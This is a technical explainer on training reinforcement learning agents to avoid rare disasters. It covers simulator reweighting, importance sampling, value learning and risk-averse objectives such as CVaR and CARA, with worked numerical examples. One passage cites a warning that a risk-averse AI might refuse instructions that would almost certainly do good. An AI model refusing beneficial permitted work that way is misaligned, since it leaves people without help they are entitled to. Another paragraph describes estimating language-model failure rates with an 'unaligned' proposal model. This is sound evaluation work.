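A prior assumption about the probability of a disaster can help an agent that hasn't yet seen one. Laplace's rule of succession estimates this probability as (k + 1)/(N + 2) after k disasters in N tries, so the estimate stays above 1 in 5,000 until the agent has made about 5,000 tries without a disaster. At the true odds, fewer than 1% of agents get that far. But the designer has to tell the agent that a loss of 5,000 is possible, and the same rule would make a harmless job look dangerous for about 5,000 tries.

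### Setting the conditions in a simulator

A robot simulator often lets the trainer set conditions that are random in real life, such as the position of a wall or the state of a joint. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method called ALOQ for such simulators. The trainer must supply the exact or approximate probability of each condition, but doesn't need to know which conditions are dangerous.

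ALOQ relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a quantity from past observations and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Here it predicts the return for any combination of policy and condition. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the trials so far. Returns change abruptly where a disaster begins, so ALOQ first stretches the scale of the inputs in some places and compresses it in others.
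2. For each candidate policy, average the predicted returns over all the conditions, using their probabilities. This gives an estimated average return and an uncertainty.
3. Choose the policy with the highest sum of estimated return and a multiple of the uncertainty, so that promising but little-tested policies get a chance.
4. Choose the condition that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average, and run one trial.
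5. Run a second trial on the policy that currently looks best, to check it.

A simulator that could switch the disaster on and off could test each condition as often as needed for the estimate, then weight the results by each condition's probability. For example, suppose the disaster has a probability of 0.001, and the fast job returns 2 without it and −4,998 with it. Trying the job once in each setting and weighting the returns by 0.999 and 0.001 gives an average of −3.

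Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2020) tested the method more fully in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature*. In one task, a simulated arm with three joints had to reach a target, but certain angles of the first joint had a 5% chance of breaking the arm, which carried a penalty of 2,000. The average penalty for using those angles was therefore 100, the same as for missing the target by a full unit of distance. ALOQ learned to avoid them while still getting close to the target. The comparison methods included REINFORCE, TRPO (a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update) and a version of the same search that treated the conditions as noise. REINFORCE and TRPO solved the task when nothing could break, but when the arm could break, they settled on poor policies and had not recovered after 10,000 trials.

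In a second task, a wall could be near the arm, and hitting it carried a penalty of 2,500. The ten wall positions closest to the arm each had a probability of only 0.75%. ALOQ again did much better than the comparison methods. A version that drew its training conditions at random also learned to avoid the wall, but more slowly.

The most useful test for learned aversion measured how often things went badly wrong. It used an arm whose joint friction was unknown, and too much torque could damage the joints. Paul and colleagues estimated a distribution for the friction from simulated trials, then trained three policies and tested each on 1,000 draws from that distribution.

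| Training method | Average cost | Share of tests with a severe cost |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 0.2% |
| ALOQ with randomly drawn training conditions | 25.95 | 5.5% |
| Best policy for the single most likely friction | 28.76 | 4.2% |

ALOQ cut severe outcomes by more than 95%. The method in the middle row also averages over conditions, yet it had slightly more severe outcomes than the method that didn't average. Its random trials evidently provided too little information about the dangerous conditions for the average to be accurate. The test conditions came from the same estimated distribution as the training conditions, so the result doesn't show how well ALOQ works when that estimate is badly wrong.

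Results for an older method by Williams, Santner and Notz support the same point. The method also averages over conditions, but it failed completely on two mathematical test functions that Paul and colleagues designed around rare events, while ALOQ came close to the best policy.

ALOQ also helped prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Each of four legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, which made 81 possible conditions. When damage occurred, ALOQ's policy had an average return of 77.7, while the policy that was best for an undamaged robot averaged 65.5. Damage was not very rare, since at least one leg was damaged 48% of the time.

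An inaccurate simulator can undo these gains. In another experiment, a robot arm had to hit a hanging ball at a set speed, with a 5% chance that one joint would stick. Policies trained only in simulation had a median return of 4.23 on the real arm. A variant of ALOQ that mixed simulated and physical trials reached 28.18, 89.18 and 93.60 in three runs, after 13, 34 and 48 physical trials.

### Averaging compared with sampling

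ALOQ differs from ordinary training in several ways at once. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) ran a cleaner comparison in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, training every agent using TRPO with a neural network. One group trained on conditions drawn at their natural rates. The other trained on the probability-weighted sum of the gradients for every possible condition.

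In the first task, a simulated half-cheetah earned the most reward by running at a speed of 2. In 2% of trials, the target speed was 4 and came with a large bonus, so the rare event was a gain. In the second task, a four-legged "ant" was rewarded for speed, but speeds above 2 carried a 5% chance of damage, which brought a large penalty and ended the trial.

| Training method | Half-cheetah, median return | Ant, median return |
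|---|---|---|
| Conditions sampled at natural rates | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| Exact sum over conditions | 2,796 | 273 |
| Fingerprint policy optimisation | 5,464 | 674 |

Each median covers ten training runs. Averaging did clearly better on both tasks, and in the ant task even its lower quartile (256) was far above the upper quartile of the agents trained with sampling (−1,585). The ants trained with sampling had been doing better until about 750 updates into training, when they learned to run faster than 2. By the end, they exceeded that speed about half the time. The half-cheetahs trained with sampling ignored the rare bonus and stayed close to a speed of 2, while those trained with the exact sum ran at a range of speeds between 2 and 4.

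The third method in the table, fingerprint policy optimisation, did better still. Before each update, it chooses how common each condition should be in the next batch of trials. To do this, it summarizes the current policy in a few numbers, the "fingerprint", and uses a Gaussian process to predict which mix of conditions will improve the policy most. In the ant task's trials, it raised the probability of damage from 5% to about 50%.

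That makes each gradient biased, yet the agents learned more than they did from the exact average. The exact average removes only the noise from the condition, and a walking robot's gradient has plenty of noise from other sources. Exaggerating the danger also did little harm here, because running faster than 2 was a bad choice at either probability. Where a risk is worth taking, the same exaggeration could lead an agent to avoid it. Paul and colleagues guard against this by scoring each new policy with the exact average over conditions, so the method still depends on knowing the true probabilities.

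### How value learning averages across paths

Value learning partly averages over outcomes without a simulator or a separate model. A temporal-difference update replaces the rest of the trial with the estimated value of the next state. That estimate draws on every earlier visit to the state, whatever path the agent took to get there, so the agent can combine parts of different trials into a path that no single trial followed.

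Suppose a disaster happens only if five steps in a row go wrong, each with probability 0.1, and the trial otherwise ends safely, so the probability of disaster is 1 in 100,000. If trials can start at any stage, the agent can observe each step 1,000 times, or 5,000 steps in total, and multiply the five estimated probabilities to estimate the probability of disaster. Each of the five estimates has a relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the true value) of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The product's relative variance is about five times that, 0.045, so the product is typically off by about 21%.

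With N full rollouts, the relative variance is about 100,000/N, so matching that precision takes about 2.2 million rollouts. These take far more steps but produce only about 22 disasters, while observing the last step 1,000 times produces about 100. Saving steps is worth the extra disasters in a simulator, but not nearly worth them on real jobs.

The advantage disappears if every trial starts at the beginning, because multiplying the five observed frequencies then gives the share of rollouts that ended in disaster. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) proved that the gain depends on the extent to which different paths pass through the same states, and that it could be "enormous or nonexistent".

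*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) shows how large the gain can be when an event is rare. It studies least-squares temporal-difference learning, which estimates how often each state leads to each other state and then solves for all the values at once. The test problem is a line of 20, 40 or 80 states. An agent moves at most one place per step and tends to stay near the middle or one of the ends. The task is to estimate how long the agent will take to reach an end and how likely it is to reach a particular end first.

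With full rollouts, the relative error grew exponentially with the number of states. With value learning from single steps, the relative variance grew more slowly than the cube of that number. Cheng and Weare proved a cubic limit for a broad class of problems that meet three conditions:

- The starting points of the observed steps cover every state reasonably often.
- Steps of ordinary probability connect all the states, including the rare outcome.
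- Long jumps between distant states are very unlikely.

The first condition is essential. When the starting points followed the agent's usual behavior instead of covering the states evenly, the error of value learning also grew exponentially. With 80 states, the method usually gave no estimate because the data contained no steps from some of the rare states.

The fast job effectively fails the second condition because its disaster happens in a single step, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. No intermediate states lead up to it, so there is nothing to combine. Cheng and Weare also evaluated a fixed policy and didn't test whether better estimates led to better choices. They warn that the more common online form of temporal-difference learning, which adjusts its estimates step by step, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

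### Full and sampled deals in games of chance

Card and dice games allow a cleaner comparison because their probabilities are known exactly. Many poker programs learn by *counterfactual regret minimization*. The program plays against itself and, for each decision, keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy. It then favors the actions with the highest totals. The full version goes through every possible deal on each pass and weights the results by probability, while the chance-sampled version draws one deal per pass. Researchers judge the resulting strategy by its *exploitability*, the amount it would lose to the best possible opponent.

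In poker, sampling works better than the basic method of averaging over every random outcome, because each pass takes so much less computation that the extra noise is worth accepting. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) closed the gap by making the averaging more efficient. A player can't see the opponent's cards, so that player's choices can be calculated once and reused for every hand the opponent might hold.

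Johanson and colleagues used this to average over both players' private cards while still sampling the shared ones. In two small versions of Texas hold'em, it converged much faster than sampling everything. Averaging over only one player's cards was slower than sampling, because it did more work per pass without the full benefit. In simplified versions of the complete game, sampling did better in the smallest one, but averaging overtook it as the versions became more detailed.

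The dice game Bluff has no shared rolls, so the method averaged over every chance outcome. It converged significantly faster than sampling. The basic full version would have needed 441 passes through the players' actions to do the same work as one of these passes.

Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues' *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* reports a larger advantage for sampling. In the card game Goofspiel, their sampled methods needed a few million game positions to reach a quality that took the full version 2.5 billion. Those methods also sampled the players' actions, though, so the reduction doesn't come from sampling chance events alone. In a hidden-move version of tic-tac-toe, sampling a single playthrough did worse than the full version. *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) also notes that sampling noise can significantly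 affect long-term convergence.

A program can also keep sampling but spread the outcomes more evenly. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives each chance event its own sequence of evenly spaced numbers with a random starting point. Each outcome keeps its correct probability, but its observed frequency approaches that probability much faster than with independent draws. Exploitability fell by 27.64% in Kuhn poker and 24.59% in Leduc poker, two very small games, with no measurable extra time. The method had no detectable benefit in Liar's Dice or in four endgames from full-scale poker. In those endgames, the program typically met each chance event only 3 to 10 times, too few for even spacing to matter.

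In the fast job, this sequence would space successive disasters 610, 987 or 1,597 tries apart. Every agent would then meet a disaster within 1,597 tries, whereas about 20% of agents with independent draws would not. An agent with only 500 tries would still have a 50% chance of missing it, compared with 61% for independent draws.

None of these games contains a rare disaster, and exploitability measures how good a whole strategy is. The results are therefore better evidence about when averaging is worth its computing time than about how agents learn to avoid disasters.

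### Disasters missing from the model

A model trained on 500 clean tries of the fast job predicts a reward of 2 every time. The agent could simulate a million more tries and get 2 from all of them, so averaging the model's predictions would not correct the mistake.

A model can also include the possibility of disaster but give the losses the wrong distribution. Paul and colleagues make this objection to PILCO, a method that learns from a few trials how a robot moves and assumes that its prediction errors follow a bell curve. A bell curve with the fast job's true mean and standard deviation would predict losses of more than 100 on about a quarter of tries and practically never a loss of 5,000. The average reward for that one job would still be right, but the average could be badly wrong in a longer task, where the size of a loss affects what the agent can do next.

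Tries without a disaster raise an agent's confidence only slowly. It needs about 15,000 of them before it can be 95% confident that the probability of a disaster is below the break-even point of 1 in 5,000.

A simulator contains only the conditions its designers included, so it can leave out a disaster too. For the six-legged robot, Paul and colleagues left out damage to the two middle legs because it has relatively little effect on walking. That simplification was reasonable, but if they had been wrong about those legs, ALOQ would have given that danger zero weight.

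## Can disasters be simulated more often and then weighted down?

A simulator can produce disasters more often than they really occur, and the learner can then give each one less weight to correct for the higher rate. For the two jobs, this gives the same precision with about one five-hundredth of the trials. The method requires knowing the disaster's true probability, and it can do worse than ordinary sampling if the simulation rate is badly chosen. Researchers have mostly used it to estimate the risk of a fixed policy, and few experiments test whether it teaches an agent to avoid that risk.

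### Weighting the fast job

Suppose a simulator makes the fast job end in disaster half the time instead of once in 1,000 tries. The plain average reward is then −2,498, which greatly exaggerates the danger. If a disaster lost 500 instead of 5,000, the plain average would be −248, and an agent would refuse a job that is worth taking.

Importance weighting corrects the exaggeration by multiplying each reward by its weight, the true probability divided by the simulated one.

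| Outcome | True probability | Simulated probability | Weight | Reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 2 | 3.996 |
| Disaster | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | −4,998 | −9.996 |

The weighted rewards average −3, the correct value. The simulated disaster rate cancels out of the average, so any rate gives the right answer in the long run as long as both outcomes can occur.

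The standard deviation falls from 158 to 7, so reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 50 tries instead of the 25,000 that ordinary sampling needed. Both sets of tries include about 25 disasters, so the saving comes entirely from skipping uneventful tries and would not help on real jobs.

Weighting also makes forgetting and clipping less of a problem. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary learner that keeps taking the fast job overrates it on 94% of tries. The weighted learner's estimate varies around −3 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so it seldom rises above the safe job's value of 1. If the designer clips rewards at −10 after weighting them, the disaster's weighted reward of −9.996 is unchanged.

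The policy update improves too. If the agent picks each job half the time, θ changes by −0.5 after the safe job, by about +2 after a fast job without a disaster, and by about −5 after a disaster. Three in four updates now move the agent toward the safe job, and all are far smaller in magnitude than the −2,499 of ordinary REINFORCE.

### The best simulation rate

Let T be the disaster's contribution to the average reward, 0.001 × (−4,998) = −4.998, and let U be the contribution of the normal outcome, 0.999 × 2 = 1.998. If the simulator produces disasters at rate q, the variance of one weighted reward is:

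T²/q + U²/(1 − q) − (T + U)²

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives |T|/q = |U|/(1 − q), so the best rate is:

q = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

Variance is lowest when each outcome is simulated in proportion to the size of its contribution to the average. For the fast job, that means simulating a disaster on 71% of tries. The best rate would remove all the variance if T and U had the same sign, but one is a loss and the other a gain, so a variance of 40 remains.

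| Simulated disaster rate | Variance of one weighted reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the true rate) | 24,975 |
| 1% | 2,493 |
| 10% | 245 |
| 50% | 49 |
| 71% (the best rate) | 40 |
| 99% | 415 |
| 99.99% | 39,936 |

Any rate between about 10% and 99% works well enough, but the 99.99% rate in the last row is worse than ordinary sampling because it makes the normal outcome the rare one. Nearly every try gives a weighted reward of −5, and one in 10,000 gives +19,980. After 100 tries, an agent would almost certainly have an average of −5 and see no variation that might reveal the error. In the version with a loss of 500, it would estimate the job's value at −0.5 instead of 1.5 and refuse it.

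Estimates from small samples can therefore look reassuring when they are wrong. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) use only sampling distributions that keep the variance finite. They warn that even this doesn't guarantee stable estimates from a fixed number of samples.

### When weights multiply along a path

In a longer task, the weight of a whole trial is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that doesn't end the trial, so 98% of real trials contain no disaster. If the simulator raises the chance to 50% at every step, a trial without a disaster comes up about once in a million trials and has a weight of about a million. The learner has no data on disaster-free trials until one appears.

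A rate of 5% per step works far better, because about 64% of trials then contain a disaster and a trial without one has a weight of only 2.7. A rate that works well for a single decision can therefore work very badly when the simulator applies it at every step.

De Asis, Graves and Sutton (2023) note in *Value-Aware Importance Weighting for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the variance can grow exponentially with the length of the task. One of the usual remedies they review is to clip large weights, which introduces bias. If we clip the weights at 1 in the 50% simulation of the fast job, its estimated value falls from −3 to −4. This error is harmless because both values are below the safe job's 1. With a loss of 500, however, clipping lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes the fast job look worse than the safe one when it is actually better.

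De Asis and colleagues propose weights that also account for the estimated value of each option. These have lower variance than ordinary weights, but inaccurate value estimates can bias them over several steps. With only two possibilities, such as disaster and no disaster, the new weights are identical to the ordinary ones.

Another remedy is to weight states instead of paths. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, estimated how often a queue at two connected service stations grows too long. They simulated a busier system and trained a neural network to estimate how common each state is in the real system relative to the busier one. They compared this method with path weights, using about the same amount of simulated data for each. For an overflow with a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, the typical error was 23% to 31% of the true value with state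 weights and 186% with path weights. For an overflow about 18 times rarer, the errors were about 46% with state weights and 324% with path weights.

### Finding the rate during learning

The best rate depends on T and U, which a learner doesn't know at the start. Frank, working with Shie Mannor and Doina Precup, published an algorithm in 2008 that estimates them as it goes. It requires the true disaster probability in each state, written ε, and a simulator that lets the trainer change that probability. It doesn't need to know anything else about how the environment works. The algorithm has six steps:

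1. Start with a simulated disaster rate of 1/2 in every state.
2. Choose an action from the policy, then let the simulator produce a disaster at the current rate for that state.
3. Compute the importance weight w of what happened.
4. Move the state's value toward w[R + γV(S′)], and pass part of the change back to the states that came before it.
5. After a disaster, update T, a running average of ε[R + γV(S′)]. Otherwise, update U, a running average of (1 − ε)[R + γV(S′)].
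6. Set the state's new rate to |T|/(|T| + |U|), but keep it between a small minimum δ and 1 − δ. Then return to step 2.

On the fast job, the rate would settle at 71%. The choice of δ matters early on, because if the first try goes well, T is still zero and the rate drops to δ until a disaster occurs. With δ at 1%, that takes another 100 tries on average.

Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated environments with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state, which the environment entered with a probability of 0.001 per step. The rare event was a gain averaging 10,000, against ordinary rewards of about 1. They compared the algorithm with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which was given 2,300 real steps for each step of the new algorithm, so that each set of 2,300 had a 90% chance of including the rare event. Averaged over 70 runs, the new algorithm still estimated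 the starting state's value more accurately. It did almost as well as an older method that requires every transition probability to be known and controllable.

The second test simulated a telecommunications network of ten cities joined by nine links. There were no spare routes, so any broken link left traffic undelivered and brought a large penalty. Frank and colleagues put the daily chance of at least one failure at about 0.009, although the failure rate they give for each link, once in four years, implies about 0.006. The algorithm raised this daily chance to 0.155, which meant that each link failed about every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly. Ordinary learning eventually reached the same value, but with much more noise.

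Neither test measures how well an agent avoids disasters, because both evaluate a fixed policy and the agent's actions don't affect whether the rare event happens. The network agent had no chance to build a spare link in response to what it had learned.

### Learning the policy and the rates together

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the idea to an agent whose policy is still changing. The method alternates between updating the policy and updating the simulator's settings, such as the probability of strong wind. The policy-gradient update multiplies each trial's gradient by its importance weight, and the settings are changed to reduce the variance of that update. The trainer has to know the true probabilities of the settings but doesn't have to say which are dangerous.

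Rare events with huge penalties also make it hard to choose a step size, because a step that suits ordinary trials can be far too large for the rare ones. Ciosek and Whiteson therefore adjust the step size separately for each policy parameter, using an estimate of the curvature of the average return.

The main tests used the mountain car task. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted to the right and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. The comparison method made the same policy updates but left the simulator at its natural settings. All results are averages over 48 runs.

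| Task | What the new method learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car can detect the rare event | To simulate it about 80% of the time | Much lower average penalty, but slower progress on normal episodes |
| The car can't detect the rare event | To simulate it about 90% of the time | Much lower average penalty, and it soon caught up on normal episodes |
| The rare event requires two separate triggers | To make both triggers likely | Lower average penalty |
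| A robot arm sometimes has a wall close by | To keep clear of the wall even when it is near | Solved the task, while the comparison method failed |

In the first task, the comparison method learned to handle normal episodes, which made up nearly all its data, but its average penalty hardly improved. The learned rates are close to what the formula for the best rate would give. If both kinds of episode took equally long, the rare ones would account for 91% of the average penalty.

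In the mountain car tasks, the agent can't prevent the rare event and only learns to cope with it. The robot arm is a better test of whether an agent learns to avoid disasters, because it can choose movements that stay away from the wall. The published arm results support the method, but they are average penalties and don't show how often the arm hit the wall. A later alternative, the fingerprint method of Paul and colleagues, chooses simulator settings by how much they improve the policy instead of how much they reduce variance.

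### Backups for failing servers

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma et al., 2022) tested weighting on a problem where the agent can protect itself. In edge computing, small servers close to the user run programs that need a fast response, such as obstacle detection for a car. As the user moves, the agent decides which server runs the program and whether to keep a backup on another. It can't affect whether a server fails, but a backup avoids the penalty for the failure.

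Servers failed with a probability of 0.01 per time step. A failure without a usable backup carried a penalty of 4,000 in a test with three locations and 15,000 in a test with nine. Ordinary delays carried penalties between 2 and 10. The agents learned by Q-learning with importance weights, which set the simulated failure rate with the same formula as Frank and colleagues. After training, Siew and colleagues tested each agent with failures at their natural rate.

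The agent learned to keep a backup on a different server from the program. In one state of the nine-location problem, its estimated value was −75.2 for running the program without a backup, −81.2 for putting the backup on the same server, and −15.1 for putting it on another server. In both tests, the agents trained with weighting had a lower average cost than ordinary Q-learning agents that could also use backups, and a lower cost when a server failed. In the larger test, their cost in normal times was higher, because backups take up storage and have to move with the user.

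This is the most direct evidence that weighting can improve learned aversion, but the comparison has weaknesses. Siew and colleagues report that in the smaller test the ordinary agents learned only uniform or random policies and kept moving programs needlessly. These agents apparently hadn't mastered the everyday part of the task, so the gap may not be due to rare failures alone. The failures, at 1 in 100, were also ten times as common as the fast job's disaster.

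### Learned proposals

The altered distribution a simulator samples from is called the *proposal*. When a failure requires many unlucky events in a row, adjusting one rate is not enough, so recent methods train a neural network to generate the whole sequence. These methods estimate how often a finished policy fails.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum falls about twice in 100,000 trials. A second policy learns to choose the pushes. At first, it counts the worst trials so far as failures, then makes that definition stricter as it finds worse ones. This gives it something to learn from before the first real fall.

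Each method had 50,000 trials, in which ordinary sampling would produce about one fall. Ordinary sampling had an average error of about 100%. Policy-gradient training did best with several proposals at once, with an average error of 11% when the pushes came in five fixed sizes and 10% when they could have any strength. With pushes of any strength, a single proposal usually found falls to only one side, so it underestimated the failure rate by about half. Its error hardly varied between the ten repetitions (51%, with a standard deviation of 2 points), so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the mistake. Early trials also showed that the method fails when it must control many kinds of disturbance at once.

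Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they choose each *token*, or word fragment, at random, and each choice multiplies the weight by another factor. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses an altered copy of the model as the proposal. Training makes the copy more likely to produce a chosen failure, while a penalty limits how far it departs from the original. The penalty changes during training depending on how stable the importance weights are.

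They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. On their easiest events to verify, those with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation spent on training the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, 95% of estimates of such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for events that would never appear in an ordinary test, but it may not be precise enough for making decisions. In the two-job example, underestimating the disaster's probability by more than a factor of five leads to the wrong choice.

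Ordinary testing is even less practical on physical robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that fails about once in 2,800 trials, so with a limit of 50 physical tests, it would probably show no failures at all. The paper's evaluation method favors risky scenarios but still gives every scenario some chance of appearing.

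### Good estimates don't guarantee good training

A proposal that works well for estimating a risk can still fail when an agent uses it to reduce that risk. The best proposal depends on the policy, which the agent is still trying to find. The usual solution is to update both together, as OFFER does, but Lam and Meesena (2026) prove in *Safe Start* that this isn't always enough.

Some problems combine an average cost with a large penalty for a rare event. The probability of the event and the size of the gradient can both differ enormously between decisions. A step size small enough for a risky decision may make learning far too slow elsewhere, while a larger one can make the learner overshoot the answer by a wide margin.

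In their example, the learner searches for a value that a bell-curve variable very rarely exceeds. It started from zero, the middle of the curve. With a step size of 0.00001, it made very slow progress. With 0.0001, its first step overshot to about 5.4, and it then crept back. Step sizes of 0.001 or more sent it much further away. All of these runs used an efficient weighted estimate of the gradient.

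Starting from 10, far on the safe side, the same method reached the answer reliably with a well-chosen step size. Ordinary sampling from there needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable. Lam and Meesena call such a starting point a "safe start" and prove that, combined with good variance reduction, it keeps the number of samples manageable in the problems they study.

For the two jobs, a safe starting policy would almost always take the safe job. A learner relying on its own choices would then rarely try the fast job and might never find out whether it was worth taking. A simulator can avoid this by trying the fast job more often than the policy would and weighting those tries down too.

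### Splitting off the disaster

Even with weighting, the number of disasters in a batch varies by chance. Suppose the simulator produces disasters half the time, and three of four tries of the fast job end in disaster. The weighted average is then about −6.5. The trainer already knows, without estimating it from the batch, that disasters have a weight of exactly 0.001 in the true average.

A middle course is to average exactly over "disaster or no disaster" and sample everything else. The learner keeps one average for trials with a disaster and another for trials without, and combines them:

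value = 0.999 × (average without a disaster) + 0.001 × (average with a disaster)

In the batch of four, this gives 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × (−4,998) = −3, whatever the mix of outcomes. The two terms are U and T in the algorithm by Frank and colleagues, which uses them only to set the simulation rate. Their sum also estimates the state's value, without using weights.

Splitting keeps its advantage when rewards vary within each kind of outcome. Suppose the fast job's normal pay has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward after a disaster has a standard deviation of 1,000. With two tries, the variance of the estimated value is about 13,000 for ordinary sampling and 26 for simulating disasters at a 50% rate and weighting them down. Splitting, with one normal try and one disaster try, reduces the variance to 2, all of which comes from variation within each kind of outcome.

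| | Weighting | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need the disaster's true probability? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it need the rate at which disasters appear in the data? | Yes | No |
| Does it need a list of separate outcomes? | No | Yes |
| What noise remains? | The number of disasters and the variation within each outcome | Only the variation within each outcome |
| What happens in long tasks? | The weights multiply | The branches can multiply |

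The second row matters when the data come from accident records, which may overrepresent disasters by a large, unknown factor. Splitting still works on such data if the recorded accidents are typical of accidents in general. Weighting is more convenient when the danger depends on something continuous, such as wind speed, because there is no natural line between a disaster and a normal trial.

An error in the true probability affects both methods equally, as it does any average over outcomes.

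Splitting every step of the 20-step task in two would create about a million branches. If a disaster ends the trial, there are only 21 branches, one for a disaster at each step and one for a trial without a disaster. If the trial continues after a disaster, the learner can split only the current step and use estimated values for what follows, as temporal-difference learning does. Any errors in those estimates carry over into the average.

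## Is a correct average enough to make an agent cautious?

An agent that acts on correct averages refuses a risk only when the disaster's probability times the loss it would cause exceeds the reward for taking the risk. If the agent should also refuse risks that bring a net gain on average, it needs a goal that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Such a goal still depends on knowing the odds, and it is harder to learn from samples.

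### A disaster worth accepting

With a loss of 500 instead of 5,000, the fast job is better on average (1.5 against 1), so an agent that knows the exact odds takes it every time. Better estimates only make an agent choose the fast job more consistently.

An agent that maximizes the average is *risk-neutral*. It takes the fast job whenever the disaster's probability times the loss is less than the extra pay of 1. It treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500 the same as a 1 in a million chance of losing 500,000, because both lower the average by 0.5.

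An agent with a good average return can therefore still fail badly in rare cases. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that policies with similar average returns can differ sharply in their rare failures. *BCPPO* (2026) compares safety-oriented training methods over 175 runs and finds that average cost and the average of the worst costs moved together in some cases, but not reliably enough for either to replace the other.

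### Two risk-averse goals

One way to give bad outcomes more weight is to convert each outcome into a *utility* and maximize the average utility. If the utility function is concave, meaning that it rises less steeply as outcomes improve, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. *Constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA) uses this function:

u(x) = −e^(−cx)

Here x is the outcome and c sets the strength of the aversion. The sure amount that the agent values as highly as a gamble X is its *certainty equivalent*:

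CE(X) = −(1/c) ln E[e^(−cX)]

For the fast job with a loss of 500 and c = 0.01, the average inside the logarithm is 0.999 × e^(−0.02) + 0.001 × e^(4.98), or about 1.125. The job is then worth −100 × ln 1.125, or about −11.8, so the agent refuses it.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give this formula, with β as the share of outcomes that count:

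CVaR(X) = max over y of { y − E[max(y − X, 0)] / β }

For the fast job at β = 5%, the best y is 2. Only the disaster falls below it, by 500, so the CVaR is 2 − 0.001 × 500/0.05 = −8. Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all outcomes at or below the 5% quantile. That definition works for continuous outcomes but not here, because the 5% quantile is 2, which is also the highest outcome. The definition would therefore include every outcome and return the ordinary average of 1.5.

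The safe job is worth 1 under all three goals in this table.

| Goal | Fast job's value, loss of 500 | Fast job's value, loss of 5,000 | Odds below which the agent accepts a loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | −3 | 1 in 500 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −8 | −98 | 1 in 10,000 |
| CARA, c = 0.01 | −11.8 | −4,307 | About 1 in 14,700 |

Neither risk-averse goal rules out disasters altogether. In this job, CVaR at 5% has the same effect as multiplying the loss by 20. CARA's aversion grows exponentially with the loss, so c has to be chosen to suit the size of the possible losses. At c = 0.01, the agent would refuse to risk a loss of 5,000 unless the probability was below about 1 in 500 billion trillion.

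Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends CARA for AI systems, partly because an agent's choices then don't depend on how much it already has. The paper also shows that the agent's caution depends heavily on c. An agent with c = 0.000001 per dollar is nearly risk-neutral about $1,000 but strongly risk-averse about many millions. Too much risk aversion also has drawbacks. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it would slightly raise the chance of something terrible.

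### Averaging too early

The order of calculation matters when the goal is risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a paper about language models, uses the example of an even chance of $100 or nothing, with c = 0.01. The average of e^(−cX) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, so the gamble is worth −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. The agent should therefore prefer a sure $45 to the gamble.

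Suppose the training program replaces the gamble with its mean of $50 before applying the utility function. The agent then compares u(50) with u(45) and takes the gamble whatever the value of c, because any function that rises with money ranks $50 above $45. Similarly, if the program replaces the fast job's outcomes with their mean of 1.5, the agent takes that job. CVaR doesn't change this, because the worst 5% of a constant 1.5 is still 1.5.

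The program has to average utilities rather than outcomes. When the odds are known, an expected-outcome update can compute this average exactly. The average utility is −1.125 for the fast job and −0.990 for the safe one, so every update favors the safe job. With reward clipping, averaging outcomes first helped because it kept clipping from distorting the size of the loss. A utility function changes the weight of the loss on purpose, and averaging outcomes before applying it undoes that change.

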